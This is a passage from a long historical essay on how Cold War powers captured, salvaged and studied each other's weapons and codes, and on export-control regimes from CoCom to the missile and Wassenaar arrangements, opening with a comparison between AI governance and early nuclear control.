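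Zaidi and Dafoe caution that AI differs from early nuclear technology in ways that make it harder to control. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI is already in wide commercial use, costs less to enter, and depends less on materials that an authority could track. A state that can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. They also expected today's great powers to have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, which would make control easier, although they wrote that in 2021. Because the nuclear episode is a single case, and one large shock might have changed its outcome, they advise readers to learn more from how the participants formed their beliefs and made their decisions than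 from the fact that they failed.

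## Captured, sunken and seized equipment in the Cold War, 1950–1991

With no agreement on atomic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union spent the next four decades preparing to fight each other, and each wanted to know what the other's weapons could do. Their forces seldom met in battle, so they obtained most of each other's equipment through wars between their allies, accidents at sea and defections, although the Soviet Union also bought and stole Western technology on a large scale.

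### The Sidewinder and the K-13

In September 1958, Taiwanese pilots were fighting Chinese pilots over the Taiwan Strait. Their American F-86 fighters often could not get within gun range of China's Soviet-built MiG-17s, which flew higher and faster. According to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, the United States responded by rushing Taiwan the Sidewinder, a new missile that steered itself towards the heat of a jet engine. On 24 September it became the first guided missile to shoot down an aircraft in air combat. Four days later, according to We Are The Mighty's *The Best Cold War Communist Military Technology Was All Stolen*, a Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 without exploding and stuck in the airframe, and the pilot flew home with it.

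Chinese engineers took the American Sidewinder missile apart and tried to reverse-engineer it before Moscow persuaded Beijing to hand it over, according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024). Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in his memoirs that China had stalled for months and that an essential part was missing when the missile arrived. The only Soviet air-to-air missile at the time, the K-5, followed a radar beam that the pilot had to keep pointed at the target, whereas a pilot who fired a Sidewinder could turn away at once. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, according to EurAsian Times.

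Air & Space Magazine's *Sidewinder* gives a different origin, saying that Soviet engineers worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. The matching numbers fit either account, because engineers could have read them off the captured parts as easily as off a drawing, and they may well have had both.

The Sidewinder was unusually easy to copy because its design was so simple. MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets* puts the number of moving parts at roughly 24. An infrared detector behind a spinning mirror sensed the target's direction, and small fins steered the missile towards it. A notched metal wheel at the tip of each tail fin stopped the missile from rolling. The airflow spun the wheel, which then acted as a gyroscope and needed no electronics. The seeker, warhead, fuze and rocket motor were separate sections joined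 end to end, so Soviet engineers could study, copy and test each one by itself, and had very little to integrate compared with the B-29. They also already knew how to make small rocket motors, because the K-5 had one.

Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, a Soviet missile engineer, later called the captured Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". What Soviet engineers learned from it probably stayed useful for longer than their copy, the K-13, which had the same faults as the early Sidewinder. A pilot had to fire it from behind the target, and it could lose a tightly turning aircraft or home in on the sun. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018), a collection of declassified American documents, notes that many North Vietnamese fighters carried the K-13 but had limited success with it against American aircraft. The US Air Force obtained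 the fuze of a K-13 and drew up a plan to study it.

### Soviet missiles and aircraft in American hands

American forces had been collecting Soviet equipment since the Korean War. In July 1951 a MiG-15, the jet fighter that had surprised American pilots, crashed in shallow water off the North Korean coast. An American, British and South Korean force salvaged nearly all of it under fire and shipped it to Ohio for analysis. Later acquisitions required more diplomacy. When a Polish MiG-15 landed in Denmark, the Danish government let British and American specialists examine it secretly, but gave them only five days and refused to let them fly it.

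In one two-year period of the 1950s, the CIA office responsible for Soviet equipment acquired 1,815 items but had only 922 of them analysed. The armed services acquired another 2,398. The documents in the National Security Archive's collection do not identify the items, so the totals measure effort better than results.

The results are clearer for the SA-2, a Soviet missile that began shooting down American aircraft over North Vietnam in 1965. A ground radar, which NATO called Fan Song, tracked the target and guided the missile towards it, so a pilot could survive by jamming the radar or turning sharply at the right moment. In a July 1966 memo to the CIA, Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, who headed the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that pilots were having "considerable success" in avoiding the SA-2, partly because of manuals and other information the CIA had obtained (Peck,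 2020). At that point the United States did not have a complete SA-2.

Carroll gave no figures. According to American counts collected in Kenneth Werrell's history *Archie to SAM* (2005), the number of missiles fired for each aircraft lost rose from about 18 in 1965 to about 57 in 1967. The manuals account for only part of that improvement, because over the same period the Air Force and Navy also fitted more jammers, sent specialised aircraft to attack the radars, and taught pilots how to dodge the missiles.

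Israel captured SA-2 components and much other equipment from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967. American officials urgently wanted access to it for the war in Vietnam, but Israel at first showed them only lower-priority items, and they suspected that it wanted American arms in exchange. When American specialists did reach the SA-2 components, they found the Fan Song computer and radar vans too badly damaged to study. The damage made access to the radar much less useful than Peck implies when he writes that the Americans eventually got full access to the captured equipment, including the Fan Song. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still asking for a complete system afterwards.

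American pilots could also practise against captured aircraft. An Iraqi pilot defected to Israel with a MiG-21 in 1966, and Israel lent the fighter to the United States in 1968. In about a hundred flights, test pilots learned that its controls became heavy at high speed near the ground and that its pilot could see little behind him. The Air Force later formed a secret squadron of Soviet-built fighters in Nevada. By its own count, the squadron flew more than 15,000 sorties and trained almost 6,000 aircrew before it closed in 1988.

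The United States feared the Soviet MiG-25, a very fast aircraft that Western analysts thought was also an agile, long-range fighter. In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in one. Japan agreed to return the aircraft but let Japanese and American teams examine it first. They found a heavy machine built largely of steel, with vacuum tubes in its electronics and a short range at full speed. It was good at intercepting high-flying bombers but poor at dogfighting. The US Air Force had already bought the F-15, partly in response to the mistaken assessment of the MiG-25.

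### What the crew of the *Pueblo* failed to destroy

The USS *Pueblo* was a small American ship that eavesdropped on radio and radar signals. North Korean forces seized it off the port of Wonsan on 23 January 1968. One sailor died in the attack, and North Korea held the other 82 men for eleven months. The ship carried ten cipher machines of four types, along with their manuals, spare parts and lists of settings.

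The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and breaks foreign ones, questioned the crew after their release. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* describes what happened to each machine. The men had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the equipment, and they used fire axes and hammers in a room too crowded to swing them properly. They knocked components off circuit boards and left the pieces on the deck. Some spare parts survived because they were stored under the desk where an operator was keeping the radio link with Japan open. North Korean sailors were already aboard when the crew turned to the second of two KW-7s, the most widely used American cipher machine. The crew couldn't find a hammer, so they pulled out most of its circuit boards and threw them at the wall. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble working examples of three of the four types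 of machine.

Paper was also hard to destroy. Smoke drove the men burning documents onto the open deck, where gunfire hit several of them, and the burning virtually stopped. The crew had stuffed documents into weighted bags, laundry bags and mattress covers, but threw only one bag overboard. Nobody had drilled them in emergency destruction. They were also carrying key lists for November and December 1967 that Navy rules required them to have destroyed already. The Navy had posted a form authorising the destruction, but the post office had returned it undelivered.

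NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* estimates that North Korea obtained 50 to 80 per cent of the classified documents aboard the *Pueblo*, and that the crew made only about 5 per cent of the eavesdropping equipment unusable. The ship carried 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment, according to *The Cost of Capture* (2025), an article on the naval codebreaking blog Station HYPO. The worst damage was to American eavesdropping, because the documents showed which North Korean, Soviet, Chinese and North Vietnamese signals the United States could intercept and how much it understood. NSA warned that those countries might spend the next ten years changing their methods, but said it would be hard to trace any particular change to the *Pueblo* because governments alter their communications all the time.

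### The keys to the cipher machines

NSA was much calmer about the cipher machines. A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a key, a setting that its users change at least once a day. NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a chapter of its internal history, records that its director told Congress the designers had assumed an enemy would capture the machines sooner or later. The website Crypto Museum connects this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cipher's security should depend on keeping the key secret, not the equipment. The day after the seizure, NSA had users stop using the affected keys in the main systems, and it replaced the keys for later months. North Korean interrogators saved three to six months of analysis by questioning the ship's technicians, but what they learned about the machines did not let them read American messages.

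Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director, warned in the agency's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) that detailed knowledge of the machines would make it much easier for an enemy to exploit keys it had acquired secretly.

The Soviet Union was already acquiring key lists for the KW-7 cipher machine when North Korea captured two of the machines with the USS *Pueblo*. John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist short of money, had walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to sell secrets. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he delivered a KW-7 key list in early January 1968, a few weeks before the ship was seized. Within two days of the seizure, an aircraft left North Korea for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. Walker later recruited his son, his brother and a friend, and the FBI did not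 arrest him until 1985. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* concludes that his ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher the US Navy's secure communications from 1967 to 1984. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair, the full damage from losing the *Pueblo* became clear only with his arrest.

Walker claimed that he had sold mostly expired keys and that his handlers never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many people believe him. Even if he was telling the truth, expired keys were valuable to a country that had recorded the old messages, and NSA had judged the Soviet Union capable of matching keys to messages. The Soviet Union would have read American plans late, but late intelligence is more useful in a long peacetime rivalry than in a battle.

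The designers' assumption was sound, but it also made replacing a captured machine seem less urgent. According to Station HYPO, NSA modified the KW-7 after the seizure, and Walker sold the new manual. Another 30 KW-7s were lost in Vietnam. A retired officer recalls in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Decade of the Spy* that when NSA later wanted to stop sending top secret messages on the KW-7, the armed services refused because they did not believe its successor would arrive on time. By then the system's security depended on the honesty of everyone who handled a key list. Emergency destruction also remained a weakness, as the Navy found when one of its EP-3 surveillance aircraft landed in China in 2001.

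### Raising K-129

In March 1968, weeks after the *Pueblo*'s capture, the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific northwest of Hawaii with 98 men, three nuclear missiles and nuclear torpedoes. Soviet ships searched for it but never found it. American underwater microphones had picked up the accident, and the submarine USS *Halibut* found the wreck and photographed it with cameras towed on a cable. The wreck lay about 16,500 feet (5,000 metres) down, far deeper than anyone had salvaged an object of that size. The CIA hoped to recover a missile, its warhead, and the submarine's code books and cipher equipment.

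The agency described the operation in *Project Azorian*, an article from its classified journal that it released with cuts in 2010. The agency planned to grip the most valuable part of the wreck, a section 132 feet long weighing about 1,750 tons, and lift it straight up into a ship. Engineers built the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* with a pool in the middle of its hull that opened to the sea through sliding doors. From the pool, the crew would lower a huge claw on a string of steel pipe, adding 60-foot lengths until it reached the bottom. The pipe hung from a platform on bearings and pistons, which kept it steady while the ship rolled and heaved. Lockheed assembled the claw inside a roofed, submersible barge, and the ship took it aboard from below so that no satellite could photograph it.

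The CIA used the billionaire Howard Hughes as its cover story, and he announced that he would mine lumps of manganese from the seabed. The story was plausible because a mining ship would also need a long pipe and a pool in its hull, and people expected Hughes to be secretive. It convinced other companies and some diplomats that deep-sea mining was about to become a business. It also convinced the crews of two Soviet ships, who watched the work at close range in July and August 1974 without interfering. The Americans had stacked crates on their helicopter deck to block any Soviet attempt to land there.

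The claw reached the wreck and lifted it, but several of its arms broke on the way up and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. By most accounts the ship recovered about 38 feet of the bow. This section contained the bodies of six sailors, whom the crew buried at sea with military honours. Historians often say it also held two nuclear torpedoes, which the CIA has not confirmed. The missiles and the code room were lost. In early 1975 American newspapers and the columnist Jack Anderson exposed the project, and the government abandoned its plan for a second attempt.

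Estimates of the cost run from $350 million to $800 million. The engineering was extraordinary, but the intelligence looks like poor value. By 1974 the codes on board were six years old, and the missile had been in service for more than a decade. The Americans would have learned a good deal about Soviet warhead design from a complete recovery, but probably little that could have changed the course of a war.

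### Who owns a sunken warship

K-129 still belonged to the Soviet Union after it sank. Under customary international law, a sunken warship remains the property of its state no matter how long it lies on the seabed, and others need that state's permission to disturb it. A state can lose ownership if an enemy captures the ship before it sinks, or it can give up the wreck, which the United States and most other naval powers say it must do expressly. Ordinary salvage law lets someone who rescues a ship or its cargo claim a reward from the owner, but the 1989 Salvage Convention generally excludes warships unless their state decides otherwise. The American Sunken Military Craft Act of 2004 protects sunken American military ships and aircraft everywhere, and foreign ones in American waters. By the same principle, Arden would still own the radar aircraft lying off Boria's coast.

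These rules deter treasure hunters, who need a court to recognise their claim. A government that wants the secrets in a wreck does not need that recognition, and it can usually plead immunity if the owner sues in another country's courts. To enforce the rules, the owner must also know where the wreck is and notice that someone is lifting it. Soviet officials had never found K-129, and they watched the salvage without realising what it was. Even if the wreckage had later been returned, the salvagers would have kept any information they had gained from it.

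For political reasons, neither government wanted a legal dispute, which also protected the salvors. At a White House meeting in March 1975, the CIA's director, William Colby, argued against confirming the operation because that would put Moscow under pressure to respond, as President Eisenhower's admission about the U-2 spy plane had done in 1960. A loud Soviet protest would have drawn attention to the loss of a nuclear-armed submarine. The United States did not give Russia its film of the burial until 1992.

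Such salvage is even easier for a state working off its own coast, because it can keep everyone else away. In 1972 China quietly raised HMS *Poseidon*, a British submarine that had sunk off its coast in 1931. The British public learned of it only decades later.

### Stingers and other weapons in the hands of partners

Much of the equipment in the American collection came from former Soviet partners. Ghana and Somalia both let American specialists study Soviet weapons after turning away from Moscow. The United States faced the same risk with its own partners. It had delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution, and Peck thinks Soviet specialists probably examined one. Washington cut off spare parts, which grounded many of the aircraft, but it could not get them back.

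The Stinger, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile, was harder to keep track of. Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army had asked for something like it for years. American military chiefs objected that Soviet forces would capture the missile and copy or counter it, much as Arnold had objected to the proximity fuze. President Ronald Reagan overruled them, and in September 1986 guerrillas near Jalalabad used Stingers to shoot down three helicopters. Soviet special forces captured their first Stingers in January 1987.

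The Soviets responded mostly by dropping flares, shielding their aircraft's hot exhausts, and flying higher or at night. Alan Kuperman, in *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999), argues that these measures soon made the missile less effective and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to withdraw before the missile arrived. A US Army team had credited the guerrillas with shooting down 269 aircraft with 340 missiles, but it relied heavily on the guerrillas' own accounts. The true number is probably much lower, though the missile also reduced air support for Soviet troops by forcing aircraft to fly high and at night.

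After the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, the Stinger missiles became a danger to airliners everywhere. The CIA began buying them back with about $10 million and sought another $55 million in 1993. According to Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars* (2004), the agency paid between $80,000 and $150,000 for each missile, far more than the Stingers had cost new. Commanders learned from the high price how much their missiles were worth, and some held out for more. Iran was also buying them. Coll estimates that the CIA had distributed about 2,300 Stingers and that some 600 were still missing in 1996. Those were gradually becoming less dangerous, because the battery that powers and cools the seeker deteriorates in storage.

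### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States also kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, many for allied forces to use in a war. In December 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded, guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who accompanied them, helped promote the idea of putting a lock on the weapon itself. In June 1962 President John Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

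A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The first ones were little more than combination locks. In later versions, the code operates a switch deep inside the warhead, where a thief could hardly reach it without wrecking essential parts. Too many wrong guesses disable the warhead. The codes are kept separately, and officers receive them only with an order to fire. Many warheads also contain sensors that prevent arming until they detect the conditions of normal use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

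Like the cipher machines, a code lock on a nuclear weapon is secure only if its code stays secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy considered such locks unnecessary at sea and too risky if communications failed, and its missile submarines carried none during the Cold War.

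A lock also cannot protect the nuclear material or the design inside the weapon. A terrorist group could blow up a stolen warhead with ordinary explosives and scatter its plutonium. A state with its own weapons laboratory could take the warhead apart, learn from the design and build the nuclear material into a new bomb. The lock makes that slow and difficult, which gives the owner time to search, threaten or negotiate.

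When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukraine's territory, but Moscow controlled the codes. Ukraine had missile factories and capable engineers, who might eventually have replaced the controls. Its government chose to negotiate, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

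## Export controls from the Western embargo to the missile and dual-use regimes, 1949–2026

From 1949, the United States tried to slow Soviet weapons development by restricting what Soviet factories could buy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* says that the Export Control Act of that year let the president limit exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply at home. An American embargo would have achieved little by itself, because companies in Western Europe made many of the same goods.

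### Lists and exceptions in Paris

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. By the end it had seventeen members: most of NATO, Japan and Australia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article on CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, calls the committee a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

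CoCom delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods such as computers, telephone equipment and machine tools. Decisions had to be unanimous, so a single government could block a new entry. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom had no inspectors and could not punish anyone, so the embargo's effectiveness was limited by the least strict licensing office among its members.

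A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to a Soviet buyer applied to its own government, which could refuse or ask CoCom for an exception. To get one, the government had to show that the machine had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. Under one, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. When Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did the same, and some stopped seeking CoCom's approval.

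The lists at first concentrated on finished products. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more, along with "keystone" equipment, the advanced machines that a factory needs to make other products. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings on tacit knowledge, since a buyer who learns to make computers gains an industry rather than a single machine. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so Bucy's argument made the controls much broader. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on restricting ordinary personal computers, which the Soviet Union could legally buy from Taiwan or South Korea. CoCom lifted its controls on most of them in 1990.

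### The Farewell documents

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, began handing over documents on how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. The US government published some of the findings in September 1985 in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology: An Update*, a paper by the CIA and other intelligence agencies. According to the paper, defence ministries submitted requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. The commission approved a list of items to acquire and gave it to the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials, scientists who travelled abroad and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe.

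*Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, by a panel of the US National Academies, reviews this material and classified reports up to the end of 1990. The programme met more than 3,500 requests for equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the items they acquired in the West in those years were subject to export controls, and the share was about the same in the next five years. *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984), a fiercely partisan article in Air & Space Forces Magazine based on official briefings, counts more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents in the five years to 1982.

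Much of the equipment moved through diversion, in which a legal buyer in one country sends the goods on to another. The same article describes how the West German trader Richard Müller shipped American VAX computers to a company he owned in South Africa, then to West Germany and Sweden. West German and Swedish customs officers seized seven of the fifteen containers, and the rest reached the Soviet Union. Other acquisitions broke no law. For example, Soviet aircraft designers ordered drawings of the American C-5 transport and received them within months.

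The 70 per cent figure suggests that CoCom had listed what Soviet industry wanted and had often failed to keep it out. But the figure covers only items that arrived, so it cannot show how much the controls stopped. The documents are also weak evidence about the effect on Soviet weapons, because the ministries were reporting their own successes to the commission that supplied them and had reason to exaggerate. The Academies' panel found that American intelligence still had difficulty judging what the acquisitions had contributed, and that nothing comparable to Vetrov's papers had become public since.

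Official estimates of the damage should be read with the same caution. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Defense Department used the documents to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary, had told Congress in 1984 that the lead had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1960s to between three and five. The two estimates date the same 10–12 year lead a decade apart, so neither can be very precise. Although the Soviet Union had bought and stolen a great deal, the panel thought that it was still at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies in 1990.

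### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

In 1987 American officials revealed that two companies in CoCom countries had helped the Soviet Union make better submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan had supplied several nine-axis milling machines, and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk had supplied the computer controls and software. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and nine axes, or directions in which the tool or workpiece can move, let it follow the continuous curve of a large propeller blade. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and the Academies' panel says they arrived in late 1983 and early 1984.

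A fast-turning propeller lowers the pressure in the water around it until bubbles form, and the bubbles make noise when they collapse. A more accurately shaped blade lets the submarine go faster before this begins. The panel states flatly that the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, and that these substantially reduced the American ability to detect and track Soviet ships and submarines.

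It is hard to give the machines so much credit, because the Victor III submarines were already much quieter than their predecessors when they entered service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Soviet designers had other ways to reduce noise, such as mounting the engines on sound-absorbing rafts and covering the hull with rubber tiles, and the Soviet navy had probably learned from John Walker's ring how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. The Soviet Union had also received similar machines earlier. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French companies were selling them such equipment.

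The machines probably let the shipyard produce good propellers faster and more consistently. The panel makes this smaller claim in another passage, where it lists the machines among purchases that may have removed bottlenecks in military production. Congress acted on the larger claim with a 1988 trade act, under which foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules could lose access to the American market for two to five years.

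### The missile thresholds

CoCom restricted trade with the communist bloc, but by the 1980s several countries outside that bloc were developing missiles that might one day carry nuclear warheads. In 1987 the United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members. The regime is voluntary, and each government applies its guidelines through national law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime's two categories of goods. Category I covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, approving them only rarely, and may not export factories for making them. Governments have more freedom to approve exports in Category II,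 which covers less sensitive parts and complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

The designers of the regime chose 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple first nuclear warhead. A missile can trade payload for range, however, so the advertised figures do not settle its category. Suppose Arden offers a missile that carries an 800 kg warhead for 250 km. It weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 3,500 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,200 metres per second. Its speed when the propellant runs out, in metres per second, is roughly

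*v* = 2,200 × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁) − 800

where *m*₀ is the mass at launch, *m*₁ is the mass without propellant, and 800 is an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Over short distances the range is about *v*²/*g*, with *g* equal to 9.81. The 800 kg warhead gives masses of 5,300 and 1,800 kg, a speed of 1,576 metres per second and a range of about 253 km. If the buyer fits a 500 kg warhead instead, the masses are 5,000 and 1,500 kg, the speed rises to 1,849 and the range to about 348 km. Arden's missile therefore belongs in Category I.

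Exporters can still design a missile to stay just below the missile regime's range and payload thresholds. Russia, which joined the regime in 1995, offers an export version of its Iskander with a range of 280 km and a warhead of 480 kg.

The Congressional Research Service notes that experts widely regard the missile regime's standards as effective, though that opinion concerns the rules rather than their results. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) found that the regime had delayed several programmes and helped end others, including the Condor missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, but was much less effective against states determined to continue. Strong US pressure on Argentina and the country's return to civilian rule also help explain Condor's end. North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan.

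### Drones that count as aircraft

The regime exempts aircraft with a pilot. A large surveillance drone therefore fell into Category I, while an F-16, which can carry several tonnes of bombs much farther than 300 km, did not. This became a problem for American manufacturers once China began selling armed drones. From 2017 the United States proposed that the other members relax the guidelines for slower drones. They did not, so in July 2020 the Trump administration began, on its own, to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km per hour. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), a paper by the State Department official in charge, defended this as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the policy.

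The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. Reuters reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than a hundred MQ-9 drones. In *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, Kuramitsu (2025) writes that an official told Reuters the aim was to replace Turkey and China as the leading supplier. She also cites a report that Washington was still withholding large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture their technology.

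Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for conventionally armed missiles, which states also increasingly use in ordinary wars. His warning has some force, because a cruise missile is an uncrewed aircraft. But two RAND studies, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service considers the effect of the American policy uncertain.

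A Commerce Department rule of 13 August 2026 relaxed separate American controls on commercial drones but left the 300 km threshold unchanged. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), national security controls now generally begin at three hours of flying time, up from 30 minutes. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026), exporters can now send many smaller drones to most countries without a licence, though not to military users in certain countries. The department kept stricter rules for short-range drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems, because someone could buy a cheap drone just to remove the expensive equipment.

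China revised its own rules two months later. From 18 November 2026 its exporters need a licence for specified drones and airships, for autopilots and engines designed for them, and for some of the technology used to make them, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). China agreed in 1992 to follow the missile regime's guidelines but is not a member.

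### How the Khan network got round the lists

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering company that helped to develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He went home in 1975 with designs and, just as usefully, the names of the companies that made the parts. Control lists at the time covered equipment specially designed for enrichment but left out many of its ordinary components, so Pakistan could buy a plant in pieces. It ordered British inverters, which regulate the speed of electric motors and are also used in the textile industry. Britain added inverters to its control list only after the purchase became known.

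Khan later used this buying network to sell to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought its first few machines in 1997 and ordered about 10,000 of a more advanced type in 2000. By then European licensing offices were more alert, so the network had many of the parts made where controls were weak or absent, and no single supplier had to know what the finished plant would do. A Malaysian company machined thousands of aluminium components from drawings brought by a Swiss engineer, and later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a company in South Africa built piping. Khan's partner B. S. A. Tahir ran the business from Dubai, where goods could be given new papers and owners before being shipped on.

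American and British intelligence agencies had been watching, and in October 2003 they learned that centrifuge parts were being shipped to Libya aboard the *BBC China*. The ship's German owner agreed to send it to an Italian port, where officials removed the containers. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. The supplier network could deliver hardware faster than Libya could learn to use it. Inspectors found that Libya had bought many components but few rotors, the hardest part to make, and had run only small groups of machines.

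President George W. Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to stop such shipments. Five months earlier, Spanish marines had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because no law prohibited the sale. The initiative's members, now more than a hundred states, promise to use their existing powers in their own ports and waters and on ships under their flags, but it gave them no new right to board ships. Some members, such as Panama and Liberia, have also agreed in advance to consider American requests to board their ships. American officials presented the *BBC China* operation as an early success for the initiative, but John Wolf, then in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department, later said it had been separate.

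The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to address gaps in national law. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery, and to control the export, transit, brokering and financing of related goods. The resolution reaches further than the supplier clubs, whose rules apply only to their members. Had it been in force earlier, it would have obliged Malaysia to regulate the factory that supplied Libya. But it contains no common control list, and the committee that reviews national reports cannot punish a state that does little. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

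### Wassenaar without agreement

CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the bloc it was created to contain had disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia, and names no target country. Members keep common lists of controlled items and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each makes its own licensing decisions and may sell what another has refused. They can change the lists only by consensus. This worked tolerably while most of them worried about the same few countries, such as North Korea and Iran. In 2013 they could still agree to add software for breaking into computers to the lists.

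Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have still needed Russia's consent to update their control lists, although it is the country many of them most want to restrict. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has obstructed changes and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. Western governments have responded by acting outside the arrangement. They coordinated their sanctions on Russia, and in 2024 the United States adopted new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment alongside similar measures by allies. The European Union added such items to its own list in 2025. Governments can adopt these measures faster than they can change the Wassenaar lists, but exporters then face rules that differ from one country to the next.

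Some former American officials and analysts have therefore proposed a new CoCom aimed at China and Russia. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They argue that even under favourable conditions, CoCom's lists kept growing, controlled goods kept leaking out, and enforcement kept setting the allies against one another. In the early 1980s, for example, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore it. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10 per cent of the allies' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals they need.

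Their other main argument is that China is better able to absorb foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. At one chemical plant, they made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly improved on the technology they acquired, so each leak may be worth more to China than it was to the Soviet Union.

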